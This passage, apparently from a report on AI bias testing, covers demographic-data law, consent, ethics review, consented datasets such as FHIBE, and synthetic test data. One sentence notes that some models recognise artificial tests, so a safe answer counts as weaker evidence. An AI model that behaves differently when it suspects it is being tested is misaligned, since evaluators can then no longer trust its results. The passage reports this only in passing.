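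The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and Regulation B, which implements it, generally bar lenders from asking applicants about their race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. Lawmakers thought that lenders could not discriminate based on information they did not have. Mortgages are the main exception, because other rules require lenders to collect and report these data.

Regulation B also lets a lender ask applicants about traits such as race for a self-test, a study designed to check the lender's own compliance. The lender has to tell applicants why it is asking and that they need not answer. The results can stay privileged, meaning that regulators and people suing the lender cannot obtain them, but only if the lender corrects any likely violation it finds. The privilege covers only tests that create new information, such as a survey of applicants. Reanalysing existing loan files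 doesn't qualify, so a routine statistical audit is legally riskier than a survey. Many lenders estimate race from surnames and addresses instead of asking applicants.

Federal policy has since moved away from looking for unintended discrimination. An executive order of April 2025 told agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, where a neutral practice disadvantages one group. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from Regulation B, and separately proposed requiring fewer lenders to report data on small-business loans. Together, the proposals would give lenders less reason to test for discrimination without lifting the general ban on asking applicants for sensitive data. A lender planning an audit would need to check which version of the rule applies when the audit starts.

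#### Fifty years of the Privacy Act

The US Privacy Act of 1974 limits what federal agencies may collect about people and largely stops them from sharing it with one another without consent. Its exceptions include statistical research and uses compatible with the original purpose, but none is specifically for finding bias. *The Privacy-Bias Tradeoff* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2023) examines how these restrictions affected agencies after President Biden ordered them in 2021 to check their programmes for racial and other disparities.

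Of the 25 agencies whose plans the researchers could obtain, 21 described missing demographic data as an obstacle. The researchers also looked closely at ten agencies with large programmes such as tax, food assistance and farm loans, and found that none systematically collected demographic data linked to how its programmes performed. The housing department asked people about their race only after awarding them disaster grants, so nobody could compare recipients with rejected applicants. A law meant to protect privacy had also left agencies with intrusive and unreliable data. As late as 2021, when applicants for food assistance did not state their race, officials guessed it from their appearance and recorded the guess.

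The tax authority would have needed a change in the law to link its records to census data, so the Treasury turned to statistical estimates of race, partly to avoid large-scale data sharing. But a New York hiring auditor is not allowed to use estimates.

Agencies also faced barriers other than statutes. In an earlier government survey of 79 respondents at federal agencies, which Gupta and colleagues cite, 47 named laws against sharing as a barrier to linking data, and 66 named other regulations and policies. Some agencies and companies also feared the publicity or lawsuits that might follow if they found bias. Gupta and colleagues recommend approving data collection for these assessments faster and giving only the assessment team access to the data. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so agencies are no longer under the instruction that prompted these plans, but the Privacy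 Act's limits still apply.

#### State privacy laws

Around twenty states have general privacy laws. Many of them, including Virginia's, Colorado's and Connecticut's, require consent before a company processes sensitive data such as race, religion or a health diagnosis. These laws mostly do not cover job applicants and employees, so they affect an audit of a social network or a shop more than an audit of a hiring tool. California's law covers applicants, but it gives them a right to limit some uses of sensitive data instead of requiring their consent in advance.

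Maryland's law is stricter. A company may collect or process sensitive data only if this is strictly necessary to provide or maintain a product or service that the consumer asked for. A race audit of job recommendations would be hard to justify under this rule, because users asked only for the recommendations. Illinois requires a company to get a written release before it scans the geometry of someone's face, which affects tests of face recognition. Because state laws differ in these ways, a national audit may leave out whole states, as LinkedIn's does.

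### The same audit in Amsterdam and New York

Suppose a company hires in both cities with the same CV-ranking tool, bought from a software maker. In each city, 8,000 people apply in a year, and 6,000 of them answer a voluntary question about ethnicity. Of those who answer, 4,000 belong to the majority group and 2,000 to a minority. The tool recommends 2,000 of these majority applicants (50%) and 900 of the minority applicants (45%) for interview.

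| Question | Amsterdam | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company have to run the audit? | Article 4a creates no duty | Yes, every year that it uses the tool |
| Does it have to show that other data would not do? | Yes, in writing | No |
| May it guess the missing answers? | Only if the guesses are strictly necessary and accurate enough | No |
| May an outside auditor see the records? | Doubtful | Yes, and an independent auditor is compulsory |
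| Does it have to publish the result? | No | Yes, in summary |
| When does it delete the ethnicity data? | After correcting the bias, or at the end of the retention period if sooner | Local Law 144 sets no date, and federal rules require employers to keep hiring records for at least a year |

In Amsterdam, the company deploys a high-risk system, so it relies on Article 4a(2). It records why it cannot answer the question with invented CVs or existing totals, and stores the applicants' answers where recruiters and the ranking tool cannot reach them. A small authorised team calculates the recommendation rate for each group. If the company wants outside scrutiny, the auditor can supply the code and check the totals. The company can tell the software maker that the tool recommends 45% of one group and 50% of another, but it should not send the applicants' records for retraining.

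In New York the company gives an independent auditor the records and publishes a ratio of 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.90, with a note that 2,000 applicants did not state their ethnicity. (A real audit would also cover sex, and combinations of sex and ethnicity.) In either city, the company can work out how much those 2,000 people could change the ratio, because this does not involve guessing anyone's ethnicity. If the tool recommended 600 of them and all 2,000 belonged to the minority group, that group's rate would be 1,500 out of 4,000, or 37.5%, and the ratio would fall to 0.75, below the four-fifths rule of thumb.

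Federal employment law forbids employers to adjust scores or use different cutoffs by race, so the company cannot close the gap in New York by setting a lower pass mark for the minority group. It can look for the features causing the gap, such as a penalty for career breaks, and ask the software maker to remove any that do not help predict performance.

A company that audits in both New York and Amsterdam can use the same calculation in each city, but it needs two procedures for handling the data. If it followed its New York procedure in Amsterdam, it could break EU law by giving the auditor its applicants' records. Its Amsterdam procedure would not meet New York's requirements because it lacks an independent auditor and a published summary.

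### Re-using conversations collected for a service

Many safety tests use production conversations, which are real users' conversations with a deployed AI system. The users had these conversations to get help with something, so the company needs a legal basis for also using them in tests.

Under the GDPR, testing must be compatible with the purpose for which the company collected the data, unless the user consents or a specific law allows the re-use. The company has to consider how closely the purposes are linked, what users would expect given their relationship with it, how sensitive the data are, how the re-use could affect them, and what safeguards there are. Checking whether a chatbot gave its users dangerous advice is closely linked to running the chatbot, while giving the same conversations to another company to test an unrelated product is not. Scientific research counts as compatible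 if it has proper safeguards. If the company originally relied on consent, it generally has to ask again. It also needs a legal basis for the testing itself, often its legitimate interests, and must tell users about the new purpose before it starts.

Article 9 of the GDPR bans processing sensitive data unless an exception applies, even if the new use is compatible with the purpose for which the data was collected. This matters because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, their faith and their sex lives. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice held that when data is collected in bulk and the sensitive items can't be separated from the rest at the time of collection, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban. A company therefore can't assume that a million conversations fall outside Article 9 just because most of them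 aren't sensitive.

A company that wants to know whether its chatbot gives worse answers to Muslim users could try to rely on Article 4a, because that is a test for bias. Article 4a does not help it test whether the chatbot handles suicidal users safely, even though the harm may be greater. For that test, the company would need explicit consent, another exception such as the one for research, or a way to test without the sensitive conversations. Agence Europe's *European Commission amends GDPR to authorise wider use of personal data* describes a separate Commission proposal to add an exception to Article 9 for developing and operating AI, but testers cannot rely on the exception while it is only a proposal.

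The UK applies a similar compatibility test, and its equality-monitoring exception does not cover general safety testing either. In the United States, the company's own promises matter more. If it promises in its privacy policy to use conversations only to provide the service, testing with them may count as a deceptive practice. The Federal Trade Commission has also warned companies against quietly changing their terms to allow new uses of data for AI. California also requires re-use to fit what consumers would reasonably expect, unless those consumers consent.

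When a business customer such as a hospital runs a chatbot on an AI company's model, the AI company usually handles patients' messages on the hospital's behalf. It may then use them under the GDPR only as the hospital instructs, so it cannot add them to its own test set merely because they are on its servers. Its contract with the hospital will often forbid this too.

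## Consent, ethics review and what is owed to the people in the data

A bias audit can be lawful and still harm the people whose data it uses. Organisations often know least about the groups that a biased system is most likely to hurt, which is a strong reason to collect more data about them. Those groups also tend to have the most to lose if someone misuses that data.

Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, give an example from the Covid-19 pandemic. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked for the race of everyone treated for symptoms, but state and local authorities frequently left it out, so the particular danger to Black, Indigenous and Latino people stayed largely hidden until the data improved. Similarly, companies release AI systems and then patch the egregious discrimination that the public reports, but subtler discrimination may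 never come to light. Andrus and Villeneuve still think that collecting more data is not always the answer, because it creates risks for individuals and for whole groups.

### Risks to individuals

The most obvious risk is exposure. An employer could use a file of people's sexuality or religion to discriminate against them, and a government could demand a company's records to find people to deport. It could infer someone's immigration status from their country of birth, language and contacts, even if the file doesn't record it. One answer is encryption like LinkedIn's, or a trusted third party that gives the company only group totals. This works well against snooping, but it gives people no say in how the totals are used, and some ways of anonymising data distort the results.

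Misclassification is harder to fix because there may be no single right answer. A woman might think of herself as Latina, tick "white" on a form and be treated as Black by strangers. An audit that used only the form could miss discrimination based on how others see her. Self-reporting is usually the most accurate way to learn how people identify, but a test for discrimination by appearance may need someone else's guess at their race. The tester should work out how the discrimination would happen before choosing what to record. Identities also change, so Andrus and Villeneuve want people to be able to correct their answers.

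People's data may also be used in ways they didn't expect. The US government developed a tool called PATTERN to estimate prisoners' risk of reoffending and match them with rehabilitation programmes. In March 2020 the Bureau of Prisons was told to use it for choosing which prisoners to send home during the pandemic, though nobody had gathered the data for that purpose. A company can reduce this risk by naming a narrow purpose at the start. If it can't foresee every use, it can tell people about new ones as they arise and ask whether they still agree.

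### Risks to groups

Poor and minority communities already put up with a lot of data collection, and fairness testing can become a reason for more. People may respond by withholding information. After news broke that the dating app Grindr had shared users' HIV status with analytics firms, far fewer users disclosed their status on the app. Andrus and Villeneuve suggest starting with what a community wants to find out, and using interviews or small samples where those are enough.

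Data about some members of a group can reveal things about the rest, so individual consent does not protect everyone the data affects. US immigration authorities bought mobile-phone location data to model how undocumented immigrants move. A person who never shared her location could become easier to find because others like her had shared theirs.

The group can also lose the power to define unfairness, because whoever holds the data decides which gaps to measure and how large a gap is acceptable. Insurers, for example, popularised "actuarial fairness", the idea that each person should pay for their own risk, and used it to defend charging some demographic groups more. An audit can also distract from the question of whether anyone should use the system at all.

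Andrus and Villeneuve propose giving the people in the data a share of control. In a data cooperative, members pool their data and decide together how others may use it. In a data trust, an independent trustee manages members' data for them. Some Indigenous tribes that collected their own data have replaced outsiders' "blood quantum" rules, which define membership by ancestry, with their own definitions. But cooperatives and trusts need people who understand fairness testing, and if they pay for data, the poorest people may give up the most privacy. Companies also have little reason to work with them without pressure from regulators.

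### What practitioners worry about

Many of the 38 practitioners Andrus and colleagues interviewed had run into these problems at work. A few were not confident that their own companies would use data gathered for bias tests only for that purpose. One product manager thought a company already in trouble over data could not ask users whether they were Black or white, because the question would look suspicious whatever the reason.

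Other practitioners worried that a test would not lead to any change. Policy teams sometimes asked why anyone was testing for bias against a group that company policy did not mention, and a substantial minority of the practitioners had had to shelve such work. People who gave their data to such a company would take on the risks of disclosure without any benefit. Andrus and colleagues recommend that an organisation set a clear goal and plan how to empower its teams to reach it before collecting any data.

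Healthcare was the most encouraging case. One interviewee compared giving demographic data to giving blood. A model had predicted worse outcomes from sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, for patients who spoke English as a second language. Staff traced part of the problem to a lack of Spanish-language materials about sepsis, which they could fix without changing the model. Patients have a better reason to share data with an organisation that acts on it like this.

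### What valid consent requires

Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. For special category data it must also be explicit, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Even where the law lets a tester rely on some other ground, these are good questions to ask about any test that claims to have people's agreement:

- Could the person refuse without losing a job, a benefit or a service she needs?
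- Did she know that the data would be used to test AI, and who would receive it?
- Did she agree to this use, or only to something related?
- Can she change her mind, and what can the tester still undo if she does?

A long consent form does not make consent better informed. Andrus and Villeneuve argue that people mainly need to understand what their data will be used for and who will have access to it, and that describing every technical mechanism makes this harder.

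### Faces taken without proper consent

In 2019 Google wanted face unlock on its Pixel 4 to work on all skin tones, so workers from the staffing firm Randstad offered people $5 gift cards for face scans. In a Guardian report excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Randstad allegedly instructs workers to target people of color* (2019), contractors described passing the scan off as a "selfie game" or a survey and pressuring people to sign the consent form without reading it. Fortune (2019) reports that the workers approached homeless people and students, among others, and that many people later said they had not known that the legal disclaimers gave away the right to use their faces.

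Accounts differ on who decided to target homeless people. Fortune reports that some Randstad workers blamed Google managers. The New York Times' *Atlanta Asks Google Whether It Targeted Black Homeless People* cites a source who said that no Google manager was present when the order was given. Both accounts originate with workers who spoke to the New York Daily News. Our Weekly (2019) reports that Atlanta's city attorney wrote to Google demanding answers, and The Next Web's *Google exploited homeless black people to develop the Pixel 4’s facial recognition* (2019) reports that Google suspended the programme.

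If the contractors' accounts are accurate, the signatures were very weak evidence of consent. A better consent form would not have been enough, because some workers said they were told to pick homeless people on the grounds that such people were the least likely to talk to the media. Google's aim of making the feature work for everyone was good, but it does not excuse how the data was collected.

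Scraped photographs have a simpler problem, which is that nobody asked the people involved for consent. IBM built its Diversity in Faces dataset from openly licensed Flickr photographs. Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) point out in *Saving Face* that neither the people who uploaded the pictures nor the people in them had agreed to be in a facial recognition dataset. An open copyright licence gives the photographer's permission to copy a picture, but the person in it may not even know that it is online.

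IBM's dataset was not unusual. In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (2025), Xiang, Andrews and colleagues compared 27 image datasets that researchers had used to test for bias. Most came from the web, and only four mentioned consent. People in one of those four, Dollar Street, were not told that their data might be used to develop AI. The creators of seven well-known datasets have withdrawn them, but withdrawn datasets can keep circulating inside other collections.

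#### Government photographs

The US standards agency, NIST, runs the best-known tests of face recognition. For a December 2019 study, it used about 18 million photographs of 8.5 million people, taken from mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. None of these people could easily have refused to be photographed. Police take mugshots on arrest, so the photographs include people who were never convicted. Xiang and colleagues note that datasets from agencies such as NIST often lack informed consent and compensation.

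The study also produced some of the strongest evidence of bias at the time. Many algorithms wrongly matched photographs of two different people 10 to 100 times more often when the people were Asian or African American than when they were white. Gathering millions of comparable photographs from volunteers would have been extremely hard, and the volunteers would have differed from the people police search for. This is probably the best argument for using such records without consent, but it holds only if the agency keeps the photographs secure and publishes what it finds.

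NIST's tests also included images from child-exploitation investigations, where face recognition might help identify victims. After three researchers criticised this in Slate in 2019, NIST said that the Department of Homeland Security had kept the images and never transferred them. Running the software where the images are already held avoids making more copies, but the children in the images never consented to anyone using them.

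### An audit that could not ask

Raji and colleagues faced the same difficulties when they audited face-analysis software from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai. They built a test set of 80 celebrities, with 20 photographs of each, divided equally into darker-skinned men, darker-skinned women, lighter-skinned men and lighter-skinned women. They describe three tensions this created.

Raji and colleagues found that balanced representation conflicted with privacy. Their source had far fewer photographs of Black celebrities than of white ones, so a balanced test set had to include a larger share of the photographs of Black celebrities. They say this made a photograph of a Black celebrity twice as likely to be included, though the image counts they publish seem to imply a ratio nearer eleven. They could not reach the celebrities to ask for consent. An opt-out would have been of little use to people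 who did not know they were in the dataset, and each removal would have made new results harder to compare with old ones.

Measuring groups also meant fitting people into categories. The set was balanced by skin tone and sex but not by age. The darker-skinned men averaged 41 years old and the lighter-skinned women 32, so a gap between those two groups could partly reflect age. A company could also improve its results by recognising older Black men more accurately, with no benefit to younger ones.

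The third tension was between openness and overexposure. Publicly naming companies puts pressure on them to improve, and this seems to have worked, though mainly on the task that was audited. Earlier audits had criticised Microsoft and Amazon for errors in classifying people's sex, and by 2019 their gaps between the best- and worst-served groups on that task were 0.5 percentage points or less. Clarifai, which nobody had publicly audited for it, had a gap of 19 points. But Microsoft and Amazon both still had gaps of about 29 points at guessing age, with darker-skinned women worst served. Publicity can also lead companies to restrict access to their products. IBM removed facial recognition from its public service after one audit, and Kairos put its own behind an expensive paywall after another. Once a test set is public, companies can also train on it, which makes it useless for later audits.

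Raji and colleagues conclude that a bad audit result can justify stopping a system, but that releasing one cannot be justified by a good result. They also question whether some tasks are worth auditing. Software that sorts faces into male and female can harm transgender people even when it is equally accurate for every group.

### FHIBE: a dataset built on consent

In November 2025 Sony's AI research division published the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark, or FHIBE, a set of photographs for testing whether image software is biased. In AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025), its lead researcher describes a catch-22 in which anyone who wanted to make a model fairer had to test it on unethically obtained data. FHIBE has 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, and is free to use.

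#### Recruitment, pay and withdrawal

Sony hired data vendors to recruit people online. The vendors had to tell recruits, among other things, that their pictures and demographic details would be public and that someone might use them for deepfakes or catfishing (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025, *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*). Recruits had to pass a short English test because all the materials were in English. Vendors could not pay people to recruit their friends or help them sign up, in case this pressured anyone into skimming the form.

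The people in the photographs received at least their local minimum wage for their time, and the median payment was 12 times that, far better than a $5 gift card. Still, 71.5% of the images come from lower-middle-income countries, and a generous payment is harder to refuse when money is short. Andrus and Villeneuve's worry about poorer people selling their privacy applies here too, although paying them less would hardly be fairer.

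Anyone in the dataset can withdraw at any time and keep the money. Sony promises to act within 30 days, replace the person's images with similar ones where possible, and tell everyone who has downloaded the dataset to delete the old version. Deletion depends on users complying. The consent form said that withdrawal can't undo research or software that others have already produced.

Sony also limited what it published. People gave their pronouns instead of their gender identity, because pronouns are more often already public. Sony published data on disability, pregnancy, height and weight only as totals. The team used AI to paint over bystanders and items such as licence plates, then checked every image by hand.

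#### What it revealed

FHIBE's unusually detailed labels can often show why a model does worse for some people. Three face-verification models, which check whether two photographs show the same person, were less accurate for people who use "she/her". Xiang and colleagues traced the lower accuracy to the greater variety of hairstyles in this group. A developer could fix that without collecting photographs of thousands more women.

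The labels also helped to explain why models that detect people in photographs did better on darker skin in FHIBE but better on lighter skin in another dataset, FACET. For one model, the difference by skin tone was no longer statistically significant when Xiang and colleagues looked only at pictures where most of the body was visible. An auditor with only one of these datasets and no labels for pose could easily have attributed the difference to skin tone.

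Some of the results were uglier. When the researchers asked BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about pictures, what crime a person had committed, it gave toxic answers more often for people of African or Asian ancestry. (The right answer was that it couldn't know.)

#### What consent cost, and whom it left out

Sony paid about $308,500 for 28,703 images, then rejected nearly two-thirds of them. It spent about $450,000 more on quality checks, legal services and a data platform. The total was roughly $74 per image in the final set, excluding the time of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on it.

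Problems with consent or copyright forms accounted for 5,855 of the rejected images, a fifth of everything collected. The team removed another 3,848 because the person who submitted them might not have been the person pictured. They then searched by hand for 400 of the remaining people and found 14 of them online. The team removed these 14 to be safe, although they may have submitted their own pictures. At the same rate, more than 50 of the people the team didn't search for in this way could also be online. Vendors may have made the problem worse by paying more for groups that were hard to recruit, such as older people, because this rewarded anyone willing to submit a stranger's photograph.

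The volunteers also differ from the general population. Sony excluded children because it judged the privacy and rights questions too complicated, and older people are underrepresented. Sony also excluded people who could not pass the English test and, probably because of local privacy laws, residents of mainland China, California, Illinois, Texas and Washington. The volunteers tend to stand in the middle of the picture, close to the camera, which probably helps explain why many models did better on FHIBE than on scraped photographs. A good score on FHIBE may therefore overstate how well a model works on a crowded street.

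Small groups are also a problem in FHIBE. Dividing the people by age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone produces 1,234 groups, with a median of nine images each. FHIBE's terms also forbid using it to evaluate law enforcement tools and some high-risk tools for work, education and immigration. This protects the volunteers from helping to improve systems they might object to, but an auditor of police face recognition must then use other data, perhaps photographs taken without consent.

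### When an ethics board has authority

Research ethics boards, called institutional review boards in the United States, review studies on people before they start. They can demand changes or refuse approval. Many AI tests never go before a board, because the main US regulation, the Common Rule, covers only research that the federal government conducts or funds.

The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A company that checks its own hiring tool is usually trying to learn about that tool, so the check might not count as research even if it is federally funded. The rule also covers only research that involves living people, either directly or through identifiable private information about them.

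| Test | Does a US board have legal authority? |
|---|---|
| A company checks its own product using its users' records | Usually not |
| Researchers with a federal grant photograph volunteers | Yes |
| Researchers with a federal grant download photographs that anyone can see | Often exempt from full review |
| Researchers receive records that they cannot link to anyone | Usually not |
| A company tries out an unapproved AI diagnostic device on patients | Yes, under Food and Drug Administration rules, whoever pays |

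Most universities require ethics review for research on people, regardless of who funds it, and many journals ask for evidence of that review. Maryland applies the federal standards to all research on people in the state, including privately funded research.

These rules did not cover an experiment that Facebook ran in 2012. The company changed how many emotional posts 689,003 users saw, without asking them, to find out whether their own posts would become happier or sadder. Two of the three researchers who published the results had worked on the study at Cornell University. Cornell's review board decided that it did not need to review the study, because Facebook had run the experiment and the Cornell researchers had used only the results. The journal's editors later expressed concern about the lack of consent, but acknowledged that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the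 Common Rule.

In Britain, the law requires ethics approval for some kinds of research, including drug trials and some studies of people who cannot consent. University ethics committees get their power over most other studies from the universities' own rules. Some committees can only advise, as at the University of Zurich, where researchers used AI accounts to try to persuade unsuspecting Reddit users.

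A company can also ask for review voluntarily. Sony obtained approval for FHIBE from WCG, a commercial review board, before collecting any photographs, and also carried out its own legal and ethical reviews. Hutiri and Hoag report that the collection was judged to pose no more than minimal risk because taking a photograph was unlikely to hurt anyone. But most of the danger comes from publishing the photographs alongside people's ages and ancestry, a risk Sony considered separately and compared to that of posting pictures on social media.

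Even a board with full authority may have to ignore some risks to groups. Under the Common Rule, boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy, among the study's risks. A board could therefore approve a face-recognition study because every volunteer had given valid consent, without considering whether the findings would help the police track other people who look like the volunteers.

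## Using synthetic people and records, and checking that they mislead no one

A tester who can't get valid consent, or can't afford it, may be able to test with invented people instead. Sony spent about $74 per photograph on a dataset of people who had consented, whereas an invented CV costs almost nothing and harms nobody if it leaks. Synthetic data range from CVs that someone writes from scratch to tables of imaginary patients that a program generates after learning from real patients' records. Testers can learn more about real people from synthetic data that closely resemble real records, but such data can also reveal more of those people's private information.

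### Templates with one detail changed

The simplest substitute is a template, such as an invented CV that the tester sends to the system under two names. Because nothing else changes, any consistent difference in the scores must come from the name. Economists used this method on employers long before anyone used it on AI. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) describes the classic 2004 experiment, in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent out fictitious CVs and got substantially different callback rates depending on the race the name suggested.

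Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 language models on 24,024 paired job postings each. The direction of the models' bias reversed between generations. Only one model favoured names associated with white people, and the models that favoured names associated with Black people also tended to favour women's names. A result for one model may therefore not hold for its successor, but name swaps are easy enough to repeat with every release.

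However, names are an imprecise signal of race. *AgentFairBench* (2026) reports that a panel of people took the Black-associated names in its test to indicate lower social status 56% of the time. If a system scores someone lower when they have such a name, the cause could be race, class or the name's unfamiliarity. To separate race from class, a tester would need names that signal different races but the same class. The tester shouldn't rely on a language model to check the class signal, since one model rated 93% of the Black-associated names as lower status and another rated none of them that way.

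The way a prompt signals a person's group can change the conclusion. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an experiment with 14.8 million prompts in which Tonneau and colleagues signalled the same groups in different ways. Both the size and the direction of the apparent bias depended on the signal. In another experiment, Vohra and Ravikiran changed only the names in hiring, lending and medical applications, and none of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Asking the model to rank applicants instead of rating them made about as much difference as the demographic changes did. Testers should therefore try several signals, and ask for ratings or rankings to match what the real system produces.

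A controlled swap can identify a cause of harm, but it can't measure how often the harm occurs. Suppose a name lowers an applicant's score by two points and the employer interviews everyone who reaches a cutoff. Only applicants who would otherwise have cleared the cutoff by less than two points lose an interview because of the name. Invented CVs can't show whether that happens to 40 of the group's 2,000 real applicants or to 400.

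*Bias in the Tails* (2026) notes that real CVs may contain wording and style that correlate with a group, which could make the bias worse in practice. It also describes how changing the name can raise some scores and lower others without consistently favouring either group, a harm that averages hide. To catch this, the tester should report how far apart the two scores in each pair are, as well as the average gap.

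### Personas written by a language model

A persona is an invented person whom a language model plays. Some testers have the persona talk to the system under test, perhaps as a teenager asking a chatbot about self-harm. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, that is a real failure, however unconvincing the teenager. (A safe answer is weaker evidence, because some models recognise artificial tests.)

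Other testers use personas in place of survey respondents, for example to assess whether blind people would find a chatbot's answers patronising. The evidence is then the persona's opinion, which there are good reasons to distrust.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, compared four language models from 2023 with 3,200 people across 16 identities. The people answered some questions as themselves and others as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers then checked whether models given the persona of a group member answered more like members of that group or like outsiders imagining them.

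The models' answers were often closer to outsiders' imitations of a group than to what its members wrote about themselves. Wang and her co-authors asked what life in America is like and compared the answers for each persona in 24 ways, using six measures of similarity on each of the four models. Answers were significantly closer to the imitations in 18 of the 24 comparisons for the persona with impaired vision, 16 for the non-binary persona, and 23 for the white persona. When the researchers asked GPT-4 for a visually impaired person's thoughts on immigration, its answer mentioned being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border.

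Wang and colleagues blame the training data. People rarely state their identity in what they write online, and a passage that mentions blind people may well be by someone who can see. Giving the model a name such as "Darnell Pierre" instead of the label "Black man" often brought its answers closer to what Black participants wrote, but differences remained, and using names helped less for white personas.

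The personas were also too alike. A hundred answers from GPT-4 tended to cover only three of the five points on a rating scale. Language models learn to produce likely text, which makes unusual answers less common. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes the output more random, did not solve this, because GPT-4 was writing gibberish by the time its wording was as varied as people's.

#### Newer models exaggerate group differences

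Newer models have a related problem. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, the demographic details of real survey respondents and asked for each person's answers. They compared the models with a lookup table that gives the most common answer among people with the same demographics. On a survey of values in 63 countries, the table was right 39% of the time, while the models, when asked for a single answer, were right 17% to 25% of the time. On a survey of American attitudes, the best model only tied with the table, at 59%.

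The models were much better at estimating the distribution of a whole population's answers, especially when the researchers asked for a distribution directly. A good overall match can therefore hide serious errors about groups. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% among the personas. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5% for people and up to 67% for personas. Larger models were no better in this respect, and often worse.

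Too little variation among personas can contribute to exaggerated differences between groups. Suppose that differences between political groups account for 1 unit of the variation in people's answers, and differences within those groups account for 9. Politics then explains 10% of the total variation. If the personas keep the same gap between groups but have only 1 unit of variation within them, politics explains 50%.

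Chen, Zhu and Zheng found that the gaps were also two to four times too large, and that some did not exist among real people. A team that used the personas to find the group with the strongest view on an issue would have picked the wrong group at least half the time.

Personas can also understate the differences between groups. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) reports that groups whose members answered very differently often produced very similar personas. It used other tasks, including rating the look of websites. Since the error depends on the question, a tester can't correct for it by shrinking every gap by the same amount.

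Personas are still useful for piloting a questionnaire or searching for problems that nobody has thought of. They seem safest when identity matters little to the task. Wang and colleagues found little sign of misportrayal when personas judged whether a message was toxic, though the personas' answers varied less than people's. Personas used to search for problems don't need a specified race or disability. Random personas, with details such as a cat's name and a favourite meal, produced the widest range of responses from three of the four models.

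### Generated faces

An image generator can produce a photorealistic face that belongs to no real person, then vary its skin tone while keeping the pose and lighting roughly the same. This does for images what a name swap does for text, and it has a similar weakness. Changing the skin tone may also change the hair, apparent age or nose shape, so people need to look at the pairs before the tester attributes a difference in the results to skin tone.

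Generated faces don't suit every test. An imaginary person has no true age, so these faces can't show how many years an age check is off by. They also can't show that a system recognises someone ten years later, unless the generator accurately models ageing. They may be less varied than real faces. A generator that gave every woman similar hair, for example, would have hidden the weakness that Sony's researchers traced to hairstyles. Generated faces can also still raise the question of consent if the generator was trained on scraped photographs.

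### Tables modelled on real records

The synthetic data closest to real data come from a program that learns the patterns in a table of real records, such as how age, diagnosis and survival are related, and then produces new rows with similar patterns. An auditor can run an AI system on the new rows without seeing a real patient's file. But someone still has to train the program on real files, which needs a legal basis like any other use of them.

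Synthetic tables might help with testing small groups, because a generator can produce records for as many elderly Asian women as the tester wants. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series*, divided intensive-care patients into 32 groups by age, sex and ethnicity. In each group, they used 80% of the real patients to represent the truth and the other 20% to represent the small sample an auditor might have. They then measured how well a prediction model worked on both sets and on synthetic patients. The result for the synthetic patients was closer to the truth than the result for the small real sample in 72% to 84% of the groups.

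This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the generator had trained on the same patients whose records served as the ground truth. An auditor with records for only 20% of the patients could train a generator only on those. The generator could then produce 10,000 synthetic records of elderly Asian women from 12 real ones, but they would contain hardly any more information about that group than the original 12. A margin of error calculated from all 10,000 would therefore be much too small.

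#### People who go missing from the table

Different generators can also distort the same records in different ways. *MedEqualizer* (2025) trained three generators on one set of hospital data. One produced far too few white patients who had survived, especially older women. Another produced almost the right number of these patients, and the third produced enough or too many.

Some generators are designed to change the makeup of the population. *FairTabGen* (2025) describes one that produced about 30% fewer patients from the majority racial group than the original data contained, and about 30% more from the minority group. This might help someone train a fairer model, but an auditor who used the table would be testing on a different mix of patients from the hospital's real one.

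The worst case for a bias audit is a generator that accidentally removes the bias. *Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families* (2026) compared nine generators. One collapsed, meaning that it failed to reproduce the variety in the real data, and the table it produced had no measurable disparity. An auditor who saw only that table would have concluded that the system was fair.

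Developers often don't check whether synthetic data is fair. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) looked at seven representative methods for generating tables and found that only two had been evaluated for fairness in their own papers.

#### People who can still be found in it

A synthetic table can also leak information about the people whose records were used to make it. In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a person's record tries to work out whether the generator was trained on it. This matters when being in the data is itself a secret, as it would be for a table of patients at an HIV clinic.

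*Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day* (Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso, 2022) was the first quantitative evaluation of how much privacy synthetic tables add. Most people picked at random were fairly well protected, but unusual people often remained traceable. The researchers also tested differential privacy, which adds measured randomness so that the table reveals little about whether any one person's record went into it. This method made the tables less useful, and mistakes in some of the software still let information leak.

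Newer generators also leak information about their training records. The Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre, ran a contest in which 71 participants attacked generators trained on a Czech bank's transactions. *MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025* (Shafieinejad, He and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of training records each team identified while wrongly flagging 10% of the records not used in training. Random guessing would have identified 10%. The best team identified 25% using only the synthetic table and 46% when it also had access to the generator. A tester who shares a synthetic table should therefore keep the generator private.

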